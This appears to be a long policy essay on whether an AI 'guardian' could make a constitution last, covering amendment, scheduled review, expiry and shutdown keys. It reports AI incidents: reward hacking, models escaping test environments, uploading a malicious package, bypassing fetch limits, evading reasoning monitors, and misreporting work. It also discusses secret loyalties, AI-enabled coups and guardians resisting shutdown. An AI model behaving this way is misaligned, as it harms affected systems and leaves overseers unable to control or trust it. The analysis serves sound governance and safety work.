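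Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings during a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026. Human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's publicly available models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations.

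In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues propose testing an AI system in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and building it so that supervisors can read its thoughts. Existing tests of this kind miss some problems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find hidden data in a fictional network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

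Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since added a test that does, but thinks that other gaps probably remain.

An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that its newest large model showed more signs of this than its predecessor. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognising tests is a particular problem in a guardian, because the situation that matters most, a real attempt to overthrow the constitution, may not arise for decades. Until then, its developers could only test it on simulated attempts, and a guardian that could tell these from a real one might pass every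 test and still have the wrong goal.

### Rules that get in the way of a task

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described some milder incidents. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

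In several of these cases, a model had a task to finish and treated a restriction as an obstacle. A guardian would often be in that position. Suppose a constitution requires a warrant for surveillance, and the guardian suspects some officers are planning a coup. If it cares more about stopping coups than about the warrant rule, it will break the constitution to protect it. Lincoln and Indira Gandhi also defended their emergency measures as necessary, but both eventually had to face voters.

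How often such behaviour occurs depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. But when Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, it found only the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

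Neither figure measures how often a guardian would fail. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything comparable, while the security exercises encouraged persistence and ran without the usual safeguards. The 9 in 43 may be more worrying for a guardian, because a constitution's enemies would look for the situations in which its guardian behaves worst and create them.

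Later models have also improved. When Anthropic recreated the Python incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations. A guardian would presumably be built with much better methods, so we can't infer from these incidents how often it would fail. They do show that a developer can release a system without knowing how badly it behaves under pressure.

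### Drift in the goal or the reading of the text

A guardian would have to keep learning about a changing world, and that learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and rules of thumb that isn't cleanly separated from their other knowledge. If AI systems do the same, a new experience could occasionally shift their goals.

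Besides resetting systems and taking majority votes, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having AI systems with less exposure to a case supervise and frequently retest the ones working on it. The institution could also keep its AI systems away from inputs that reliably cause trouble or, in the extreme case, forbid any reasoning that might change their values, including most philosophy. With all these options, the paper rates it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. Forbidding reasoning that might change its values would be awkward for a guardian that has to hear constitutional disputes, since it might have to refuse to consider a good argument because the argument was new.

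One of Anthropic's incidents is a small-scale example of drift in interpretation. Claude Mythos 5 began by believing it was in a simulation, then explained away one sign after another that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same signs, one at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This supports the idea of reloading an original copy to check the working ones, at least for errors that build up over a long task.

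The checker did worse when it could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behaviour, and they would have missed this incident because they too accepted the reasoning. A guardian's reviewers should therefore probably see the raw facts of a case before reading the working system's account of it.

Voting among copies of a model can't catch an error that all the copies make, as the incidents also illustrate. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. A vote among those four copies would have unanimously supported the attack. Anthropic reported these runs because they went wrong, so they don't give an error rate.

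None of this is evidence about drift over decades. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

### Successors

A developer could avoid the risk of a bad successor by never replacing the guardian, but the guardian would then have to hold off attackers with newer AI systems. It would eventually need an upgrade unless it could stop technological progress everywhere. The table shows how often AI companies now replace both their models and the rules those models are meant to follow. The dates for the rules come from the companies' published versions, and the retirement dates for Claude models come from Anthropic's deprecation schedule.

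| What changed | Period | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave | Six versions, May 2024 to December 2025 | 4 months on average |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | First version May 2023, new document January 2026 | 32 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | Release in March 2024, retirement in January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Release in June 2024, retirement in October 2025 | 16 months |
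| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Release in February 2025, retirement in February 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | September 3 to November 17, 2026 | 11 weeks |
| National constitutions | Adoption to replacement or suspension, 1789 to 2006 | Median of 19 years |

A typical national constitution lasts nineteen years. In that time, a company that retired its models after one to two years would go through ten to nineteen generations. Norway has amended its constitution often, in about one year in three, but OpenAI revised its Model Spec five times in 2025.

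This comparison is partly unfair because the companies intend to revise their rules often while they are still learning what works. These intervals don't show that a developer who wanted fixed rules couldn't keep them. Retiring a model also needn't destroy it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle reload an old one.

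Whether each successor is as faithful as the last matters more, and test results for OpenAI's 2026 models suggest that this varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

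OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Tests found that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release and confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

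OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

Within a few months, one company produced a model much better at staying within its limits, one it judged too unreliable to release, and one with a mixed record. Testing worked as a safeguard for GPT-6.1 Astra because it found the problem and the company acted on the results. A guardian's successors would need the same checks, repeated for as long as the constitution was meant to last, and somebody would have to accept the results even when they were inconvenient.

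### Alteration by the people who maintain it

Developers sometimes alter their own systems by accident. Anthropic found that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward models for the content of their reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

Deliberate alteration is a more serious threat. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document it calls Claude's constitution, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. The essay compares this with the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who held enlightened views but left no institutions that would bind his successors to them.

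The essay's remedy is outside enforcement by a body that the company can't dismiss, starting with a board of five to seven members that could delay the release of a model by 90 days. A country could similarly divide control over its guardian, so that no single official could change the guardian's weights or instructions.

Suppose any change needs the consent of three officials, and each has a 5% chance in a given year of being willing to misuse the power. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three are willing in that year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if a president appoints all three for their loyalty, they will probably agree, and the chance could be close to 5%. Constitutional courts have the same weakness when a ruler chooses the judges.

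Technical security helps against outsiders and lone insiders. Anthropic, for example, has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold its models' weights. Such measures protect less against a company's leaders, who decide what the security staff protect and from whom.

### Coups through the guardian

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let someone seize power without the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help. They describe three ways it could happen:

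- The leaders of a state or company openly make its AI systems loyal to themselves.
- Someone with access to the training process gives the systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until they have a chance to help their hidden master.
- A small group gains exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

Secret loyalties are especially dangerous in a guardian because they could survive its replacement. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a disloyal generation can pass its secret loyalty on to the next.

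The executive in the decision tree had to defy courts and citizens, but with a guardian in place, an executive would only need to control the guardian. Even if citizens all recognised the violation and trusted one another to resist, they could still lose to a machine army loyal to the executive. Forethought's essay on path-dependence describes a scenario in which Stalin has a copy of himself, or a close AI imitation, in every post in the Politburo, the police and the military. Such a regime would have had no generals to plot against him and no successor to denounce him.

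If someone took control of a guardian, the data on constitutional lifespans might show little sign of it, because he could keep the constitution in force and have the guardian interpret it in his favour.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers add rules against helping with coups to their models' instructions, audit models for secret loyalties, protect them from tampering, and share powerful capabilities among several independent groups. It is uncertain how well an audit would detect a secret loyalty. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic had the model, the full record of its actions and tools for examining its internal states, but those tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal states. An insider who planted a loyalty would also try to hide it.

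### AI that obeys the law without enforcing it

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, makes a more modest proposal: AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would work for its principal, the person or body that gives it orders, but refuse any order that would break the law. The paper calls an agent that does whatever it is told an "AI henchman."

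A law-following agent declines to take part in violations, as a conscientious soldier would, but doesn't go out and stop them. A ruler who wanted to break the law would therefore still need others to cooperate. The proposal also avoids giving one system overwhelming force and the final word on what the constitution means. If several companies supply the agents, an insider at one of them can't capture them all.

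Law-following AI protects a founding settlement less completely than a guardian would. An agent that obeys current law will accept a lawful amendment, including one that abolishes term limits, and it may have to accept the rulings of a court that the president has filled with allies. Whoever controls its training could also remove its respect for the law or add a secret exception. Law-following AI therefore depends on the same audits and security as a guardian, but a failure would be less damaging because more of the power to resist would remain outside the AI.

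### Adding the guardian's own hazard

The earlier estimates of a constitution's lifespan under a guardian assumed that the guardian never fails. Suppose instead that it removes a share *s* of the historical hazard *h*, but adds a yearly risk *g* that it stops enforcing the constitution faithfully. If both risks are constant and independent, the median lifespan is

0.693 / (*h*(1 − *s*) + *g*)

Historically, the hazard of a constitution ending has been 3.65% a year. A guardian that removes 90% of that hazard leaves 0.365% a year. If the guardian itself fails at 1% a year, the total hazard is 1.365% a year, and the constitution's median lifespan is about 51 years.

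| Guardian's yearly failure rate | Median if it removes 90% | Median if it removes 99% | Median if it removes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 years | 1,900 years | No limit |
| 0.01% | 185 years | 1,490 years | 6,930 years |
| 0.1% | 149 years | 508 years | 693 years |
| 1% | 51 years | 67 years | 69 years |
| 5% | 13 years | 14 years | 14 years |

If the guardian's own failure rate is 1%, it hardly matters whether it removes 90% of the old risks or all of them, because the constitution's survival then depends almost entirely on the guardian. Even if the guardian removed every historical cause of constitutions ending, it would have to fail less than once in about 9,500 years on average to give the constitution a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

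A guardian shortens a constitution's life if it adds more risk than it removes. For a constitution with the average historical risk of ending, a guardian that removes 90% of that risk does so if its own failure rate is above about 3.3% a year. The limit is much lower for a constitution that is already safe. Constitutions more than a hundred years old have ended at roughly 5 per 1,000 a year, which implies a median of 139 further years. A guardian that removed 90% of that risk and failed at 1% a year would cut the median to 66 years. The countries most able to build a guardian may therefore gain the least from one.

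The formula treats every failure as a yearly risk, but a wrong goal is present from the first day. If there is a chance *q* that training gave the guardian the wrong goal, and if this defeats the constitution at once, the share of constitutions surviving to year *t* is

(1 − *q*) × exp(−(*h*(1 − *s*) + *g*)*t*)

If the chance *q* that the guardian has a wrong goal from the start is 10%, the median time it stays faithful falls from 51 years to 43. A wrong goal might stay hidden until a crisis, so early good behaviour would be weak evidence that *q* was small.

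Each replacement also adds risk. If each successor has a 1% chance of being unfaithful, replacing the guardian once a year adds about 1 percentage point to the annual hazard. Replacing it every 75 days, the interval between the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra system cards, adds almost 5 points. The median lifespan would then be about 13 years, even if 90% of the historical risk were gone and there were no other failures.

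Nobody knows the real value of *g*, and it can't be estimated from the incidents of 2026. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because a guardian is most likely to fail in a crisis, when people are trying hardest to deceive or capture it. And the formula counts a failed guardian as the end of one constitution, like a coup or a defeat in war. A country can write another constitution after a coup or a defeat, but it might not be able to if the failed guardian still controlled the army.

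## Amendment, scheduled review and expiry under an AI guardian

A guardian that worked perfectly could still leave a country stuck with a bad constitution. Countries have replaced constitutions to get rid of outdated or unjust settlements, and a guardian that blocked every replacement would take that option away. Elkins and colleagues generally favour long-lived constitutions, but they accept that there are sometimes very good reasons to review one comprehensively, or even replace it, after some time. A guardian's designers would need to provide another way to get rid of outdated or unjust settlements.

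### Replacement as correction

Germany's constitution of 1871 shows how a constitution's content can become outdated. It had whole sections on railways and telegraphs, which mattered a great deal to a new union of states. The constitution ended because Germany lost the First World War and a revolution removed the emperor, not because of these sections.

Officials can often stop applying an outdated article, but a guardian that enforced the whole text couldn't let one lapse. It would have to decide how rules about telegraphs applied to the internet, and each decision would in effect be a new constitutional rule that nobody had voted for.

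Injustice is a stronger reason to want a way to change a constitution. In *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*, Dinan (2022) counted 250 conventions that American states have held to write or revise their constitutions. Maryland and Missouri held conventions in 1864 and 1865 to abolish slavery. Congress then required ten southern states to write constitutions that gave African Americans the vote. But between 1890 and 1902, five southern states held conventions that restricted African Americans' voting rights again.

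Replacing Mississippi's constitution therefore helped to remove an injustice and later to restore part of it. An AI guardian enforcing the 1868 constitution could have protected Black voters in 1890, but one installed in 1858 to enforce the constitution then in force would have protected slavery.

It is less clear that blocking change leads to breakdown. Rigid constitutions ended sooner in the 2007 model, but the model counts orderly and violent replacements the same way. For a long time, several American states did not let their legislatures propose amendments: Virginia until 1870, Kentucky until 1891 and New Hampshire until 1964. When enough people wanted a change, these states could call a convention instead.

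Change was harder when legislators stood to lose by it. As people moved west and into cities, many states kept electoral districts that favoured the older or more rural areas. The legislators who could have called a constitutional convention owed their seats to those districts. According to Dinan, movements for fairer districts sometimes campaigned for decades, and a few turned to mob violence or threatened revolution or secession.

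This is some evidence that blocked change can cause disorder, but Dinan studied conventions that took place, so the history leaves out movements that gave up. The threats also helped persuade legislators to give way. A guardian that reliably suppressed unrest would remove that pressure, and lawful change might become rarer even under the same amendment rules.

In the 1960s, after the Supreme Court required districts of equal population, courts ordered, or came close to ordering, constitutional conventions in Connecticut, New Jersey and Hawaii. An AI guardian that dominated a country or the world would have no higher court to correct it.

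On this evidence, people who can't change a constitution by one route tend to look for another, and a few will use force. The evidence doesn't show that a constitution nobody can change will collapse. There is a case for giving a guardian some means of correction either way, because a guardian strong enough to prevent collapse could allow an injustice to continue indefinitely.

### Procedures or policies

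Finnveden and colleagues suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that it could be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few "endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A guardian built on this idea would stop a president from cancelling an election, but would let the winners change any policy by lawful means. The paper also notes that this might need some of the same machinery as locking in more specific values, so having the technology wouldn't guarantee a flexible guardian.

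The goals that AI systems could preserve include making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons of mass destruction, revering a particular religion, and doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. Democratic decision-making is a procedure that leaves most questions open, but requiring reverence for a particular religion settles a question that later generations might want to reopen.

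Procedures have two advantages for a guardian. Breaches are often easy to recognise, as when a president stays in office past a two-term limit. And people who disagree about policy can still agree on how to choose a government.

However, procedures can become as outdated as policies. The division of legislative seats led to more discretionary conventions in American states than taxation and debt, the courts, or any other issue. Some states gave each county equal representation or a minimum number of seats, a procedure that came to favour rural interests as people moved to the cities. A guardian that enforced it would have kept city residents underrepresented.

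Policies on public money also became outdated. In the 1840s and 1850s, after investments in canals and railways had failed, several states held conventions to limit borrowing. In the twentieth century, states held more conventions to loosen limits on taxation.

No study has compared how long procedural and policy clauses last. The best argument for putting procedures first is that working elections let voters correct a bad policy, while good policy can't repair elections that don't work. The procedures a guardian enforces should therefore include a way to update them, such as redrawing districts after every census.

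A few prohibitions may deserve the same protection. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many groups would agree that some catastrophes must never happen, such as the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation. Voters might not get a chance to correct such a mistake.

### Amendments and who certifies them

Valid amendments will bind a guardian only if its goal is to enforce the constitution as lawfully amended, not the original text. MacAskill's plan is to check working systems against a stored original copy. That copy would predate any later amendments, so it would need a reliable way to confirm that they were genuine.

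Easily amended constitutions have tended to last longer, which is a reason to let amendments bind the guardian. But politicians in the historical data could always replace a constitution if they failed to amend it, so the data don't show how well amendment works when it is the only way to change a constitution.

Even simple votes have been hard to certify. According to concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, 50.6% of those who voted on the question in Hawaii in 1996 wanted a convention, as did 54.4% in Maryland in 2010. Neither state held one, because the rules were vague about whether a majority meant most of those answering the question or most of those voting in the election, and the legislatures chose the stricter reading. Alaskans narrowly voted for a convention in 1970, but a lawsuit over how the state had run the vote led to a second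 vote in 1972, when voters rejected a convention.

A guardian would need to know which reading was right before enforcing the result. It could decide for itself, but a system trained to protect a constitution might be too quick to find fault with an amendment. If the legislature or president decided, the guardian might have to accept a change that broke the rules, as Togo's 2024 change arguably did.

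It would be safer to give the decision to a separate body, such as an electoral commission, and have the guardian check only facts like the dates and the number of votes. The founders could also settle many doubts in advance. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an AGI could spend a long time discussing edge cases with an institution's founders, and the meaning of "majority" is an obvious one to raise. This would help less with cases nobody had imagined.

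### Different thresholds for different clauses

Dixon and Landau's tiered design would suit a guardian. Details about technology could go in the tier that is easier to amend, and provisions on elections, the amendment rule and control of the guardian could go in the harder one.

There is a little evidence that limiting what is at stake makes change easier. Dinan found that legislators were more willing to call a convention when they could control its agenda or membership. Tennessee's 1971 convention could consider only how the state classified property for taxation. But the 2007 study can't be used to test tiered amendment rules, because it gives each constitution a single score for ease of amendment.

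A high threshold for amendment can protect whoever benefits from the existing rules. Suppose counties with 30% of a state's people elect half of its legislators, and changing the districts requires a two-thirds vote. Just over a third of the legislators can block the change, and they may represent only about 20% of the people. Rules that distribute power need protection from a temporary majority, but the people who gain from those rules shouldn't be the only ones who can change them. A referendum or an independent commission could provide another way to make changes.

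### Scheduled review

Some constitutions set dates for their own review. New Hampshire's 1784 constitution required a convention after seven years. In 1792 the state replaced this with a vote every seven years on whether to hold one. Vermont had a council of censors that met every seven years and could call a convention. The council called ten between 1786 and 1870.

Fourteen American states must periodically ask their voters whether to call a constitutional convention, according to Ballotpedia's *Automatic ballot referral*. The interval is ten years in Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, and sixteen in Michigan. It is twenty in Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma. Michigan's interval was meant to give people time to find out whether the structure of government worked, according to an explanation in WCMU's *Michigan voters to decide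 if its time for a constitutional convention* (2026).

Voters nearly always refuse to call a constitutional convention in these scheduled votes. Rhode Island's official results, *2024 General Election* (2024), show 37.6% support, the highest in the five most recent state votes.

| State | Year | Interval | In favour of a convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 2026 | 16 years | 24.5%, with 15% of votes counted |
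| Rhode Island | 2024 | 10 years | 37.6% |
| New Hampshire | 2022 | 10 years | 33.9% |
| Missouri | 2022 | 20 years | 32.2% |
| Alaska | 2022 | 10 years | 29.6% |

The Michigan figure comes from *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails* (Dailey, 2026) and dates from when the Associated Press called the result on November 3. Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan, which are on opposite sides of the abortion debate, both opposed a convention. *Michigan elections* (House, 2026) reports that a coalition of unions, businesses and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million opposing it. The coalition argued that a convention would waste money and let special interests radically alter the constitution, perhaps removing provisions that voters had approved, such as the abortion rights added in 2022.

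Detailed clauses may help a constitution last by giving groups something to defend, but they also give those groups a reason to oppose any general review. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that voters overwhelmingly approved new limits on campaign spending on the same day they rejected a convention, so they weren't against change as such. They could judge the spending limits by their contents, but nobody knew what a convention would propose.

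These votes can be turned into a rough estimate of how long a settlement would last if review were the only way to end it. Suppose a review takes place every *T* years and ends the settlement with probability *a* each time. The average number of reviews until one succeeds is

1·*a* + 2·*a*(1 − *a*) + 3·*a*(1 − *a*)² + … = 1/*a*

so the expected life is *T*/*a*.

From 1970 to 2026, the fourteen states held 53 votes, and four of these (7.5%) led to conventions: New Hampshire's in 1972 and 1982, Hawaii's in 1976 and Rhode Island's in 1984. This count adds the two most recent votes to concon.info's list and omits its entry for Montana in 1970, which seems to be an error.

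| Review interval | Expected life at 7.5% approval | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 133 years | 40 years | 20 years |
| 16 years | 212 years | 64 years | 32 years |
| 20 years | 265 years | 80 years | 40 years |

The constant-hazard formula gives a mean life of 27 years for past national constitutions. A settlement reviewed every ten years would have the same mean life only if each review had a 37% chance of ending it.

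Even the figures in the first column are probably too low. A convention may propose only minor changes, and voters can reject its draft. If half of conventions led to a new settlement, the expected lives would double. Approval of conventions has also fallen. None of the 38 votes since 1986 has led to one, and if the rate is now zero, review will never end a settlement. But a true rate of 7.6% would still produce 38 failures in a row about one time in twenty, so we can't be sure that the rate has fallen to zero.

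Mandatory review can be useful even when voters rarely approve a convention. Mandatory votes have produced 25 conventions, most in New Hampshire, where the legislature couldn't propose amendments until 1964. Voters there have rejected a convention at each of the last four votes, the first two by less than two percentage points. The likely explanation is that people approve a convention more readily when they have no other way to change the constitution. If so, approval under a guardian would depend on how well ordinary amendment worked.

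All this evidence comes from states inside a federation, where national law protects many rights whatever a convention decides. Voters in an independent country could gain or lose more from a review.

A scheduled vote also needs someone to make sure it happens. Oklahoma's legislature has refused to hold one since 1970, according to concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*, even though voters rejected a proposal in 1994 to drop the requirement. Iowa's voters once approved a convention, but the legislature wouldn't pass the law needed to hold it. An AI guardian would be well suited to enforcing the schedule, since it is easy to tell whether a vote happened on time.

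### Automatic expiry

A constitution with a scheduled review continues unless people choose to change it, while one with automatic expiry ends unless they choose to renew it. Thomas Jefferson made the classic case for expiry in a letter to James Madison dated September 6, 1789. He argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but can't bind the people who come after.

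To find out how long a generation lasts, he used a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which recorded the ages of 23,994 people at death:

1. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table.
2. It would always have 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21.
3. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

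Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after nineteen years, because by then most of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead. Enforcing it for longer, he wrote, is "an act of force, and not of right". The median lifespan of actual constitutions is also nineteen years, but this is a coincidence, since he based his number on how long people lived.

Jefferson's reasoning gives a longer term today. If everyone lived to 80 and adults were spread evenly across the ages from 21, half of them would be dead after 29.5 years. If medicine eliminated ageing, which Finnveden and colleagues consider possible, the term could become so long that a constitution would almost never expire, even though people might still change their minds.

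He also rejected the objection that a power to repeal laws leaves each generation just as free. He argued that the majority cannot always get its way fairly, because representation is unequal, factions take over public bodies and bribery corrupts them. It is therefore easier to let a law lapse than to repeal it. The American states that kept outdated electoral districts are evidence for his argument.

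Madison's reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, raises three practical objections to a constitution that expires. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Regular revision would create harmful factions that might not otherwise exist. If people failed to agree on a renewal in time, the country would have no government.

Madison was even more worried about ordinary laws. If they all expired, property rights would lapse with them, and the value of property would fall as the date approached. He also rejected the idea that the dead can never bind the living. He argued that the living benefit from the improvements earlier generations made and the wars they fought, so they may fairly inherit some of the debts.

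Madison's alternative was to infer people's tacit assent to an established constitution if they didn't object to it. He admitted that this doctrine had dangers, but thought wise government could reduce them more easily than it could solve the problems of expiry. Under a guardian, the inference is much weaker because people who know they can't change the constitution have little reason to object. A guardian's designers could rely on Madison's argument only if amendment remained a realistic option.

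His point about gaps in government is still a good one. Suppose a constitution is reviewed every twenty years, and each review has a 7.5% chance of ending it and a 20% chance of deadlock. If the constitution stays in force after a deadlock, as it does under scheduled review, its expected life is about 265 years. Under automatic expiry, deadlock ends it, and its expected life falls to about 73 years (20/0.275). Most of those endings would result from deadlock, not from a decision to end the constitution.

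A guardian would make the gap more dangerous, because an armed system whose goal was to enforce a constitution would have no constitution to enforce. One solution is to let the guardian's mandate expire instead of the constitution. If nobody renewed the mandate, the guardian would give up its enforcement powers, while the constitution, the courts and property rights continued. The country would then depend on people to enforce its constitution, as every country does now.

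There is little historical evidence on how expiry dates affect constitutions. New Hampshire intended its first constitution, adopted in January 1776, to be temporary, but did not replace it until 1784. No study appears to have compared the lifespans of constitutions with and without expiry dates, and no constitution has yet renewed an AI system's mandate.

### Who may switch the guardian off

Finnveden and colleagues' *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that a dominant institution would try to keep its dominance. A guardian built to do this would resist anyone trying to switch it off. But the paper also allows for institutions that pursue their values until those values imply that they should stop. A guardian's goal could therefore include obeying a valid order to shut down, just as it includes accepting a valid amendment.

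Somebody must have the authority to order the guardian switched off, because otherwise a mistake in its goal might be permanent. But a president who could give that order alone, and who planned to break the constitution, would begin by giving it.

Suppose nine people each hold a key. In any year, each has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse it. If the guardian goes wrong, each has a 70% chance of recognising this and being willing to act. These numbers are invented, and the table is calculated as if the nine decide independently.

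| Keys needed | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance of shutdown when the guardian has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 30,000 | 90% |
| 7 of 9 | 1 in 39 million | 46% |

Requiring seven keys makes misuse very unlikely, but a faulty guardian would survive more than half the time. On these numbers, five looks like a sensible compromise. In reality the keyholders wouldn't be independent, since one party might appoint them all or a faulty guardian might deceive them all. Different groups should therefore choose the keyholders, who should have sources of information the guardian doesn't control.

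The harm from misuse also depends on what happens after a shutdown. A shutdown might, for example, suspend enforcement for thirty days and become permanent only if a public vote approves it. This would let the keyholders react quickly to a fault without giving them the power to abolish the guardian. It would also give a president thirty days to attempt a coup, so courts, police and citizens would still need to be able to resist one.

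### Short terms that grow longer

A guardian with a short mandate could become permanent if the people in control used each term to secure a longer one, a process called lock-in escape velocity. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that a group might at first make sure only that it stays in power, and fix particular laws or values later.

MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. *AGI and Lock-in* gives another reason this could happen, which is that much of the work of making institutions stable is done once, at the start, such as setting up central enforcement or a way to vet important AI systems. Once a government has done this work for a temporary guardian, making the arrangement last far longer might take little extra effort.

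The same process could help people avoid a premature decision. MacAskill imagines that once aligned human-level AI exists, a one-month global convention adopts a constitution for only a year and then renegotiates it. Each short period would give people time to decide whether they needed a longer one. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Jacob Watts objected that this too could lead gradually to lock-in, first for a month and then for a year.

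The objection is serious because lengthening the terms greatly reduces how often people decide on renewal. If a mandate is renewed for one year at a time, people will make about a thousand decisions in a thousand years. If each term is instead twice as long as the last, starting from one year, ten terms will cover 1,023 years. The tenth would last 512 years, so nearly everyone alive during it would never get to vote on it.

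Review intervals have sometimes grown in practice, though on a much smaller scale. New Hampshire went from a compulsory convention after seven years to a vote every seven years, and then every ten. Maryland's interval was originally ten years and is now twenty. Both changes reduced how often voters could ask for a revision, though neither gave anyone permanent power.

A guardian could help prevent this by refusing to recognise any renewal longer than a fixed maximum. The people whose power the guardian protects also shouldn't control the vote, the count or the information voters receive, because a renewal would then show only that they were still in charge.

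Faster change is a reason for shorter terms. If AGI made society change ten times as fast, as much would change in two years as used to in twenty, and a constitution reviewed every twenty years could be badly out of date for most of the time between reviews.

But people can't deliberate ten times as fast. If Michigan's voters had chosen in November 2026 to call a convention, it would have opened on October 5, 2027, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History*. The state's last convention began in 1961, and its constitution followed in 1963. With a two-year interval, the next review could fall due before the previous one had finished. Constant review would also give factions more to fight over, as Madison feared, and more opportunities to anyone hoping to capture the guardian.

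It would therefore make sense to review the guardian more often than the constitution. Experts could test the guardian every few months and voters or legislators could renew its mandate every year or two, while the constitution kept a ten- or twenty-year review. If something unexpected happened sooner, a large enough petition could bring the constitutional review forward. The right intervals would depend on how fast things were changing, and we can't work them out from the American votes, which all took place in a world without AGI.
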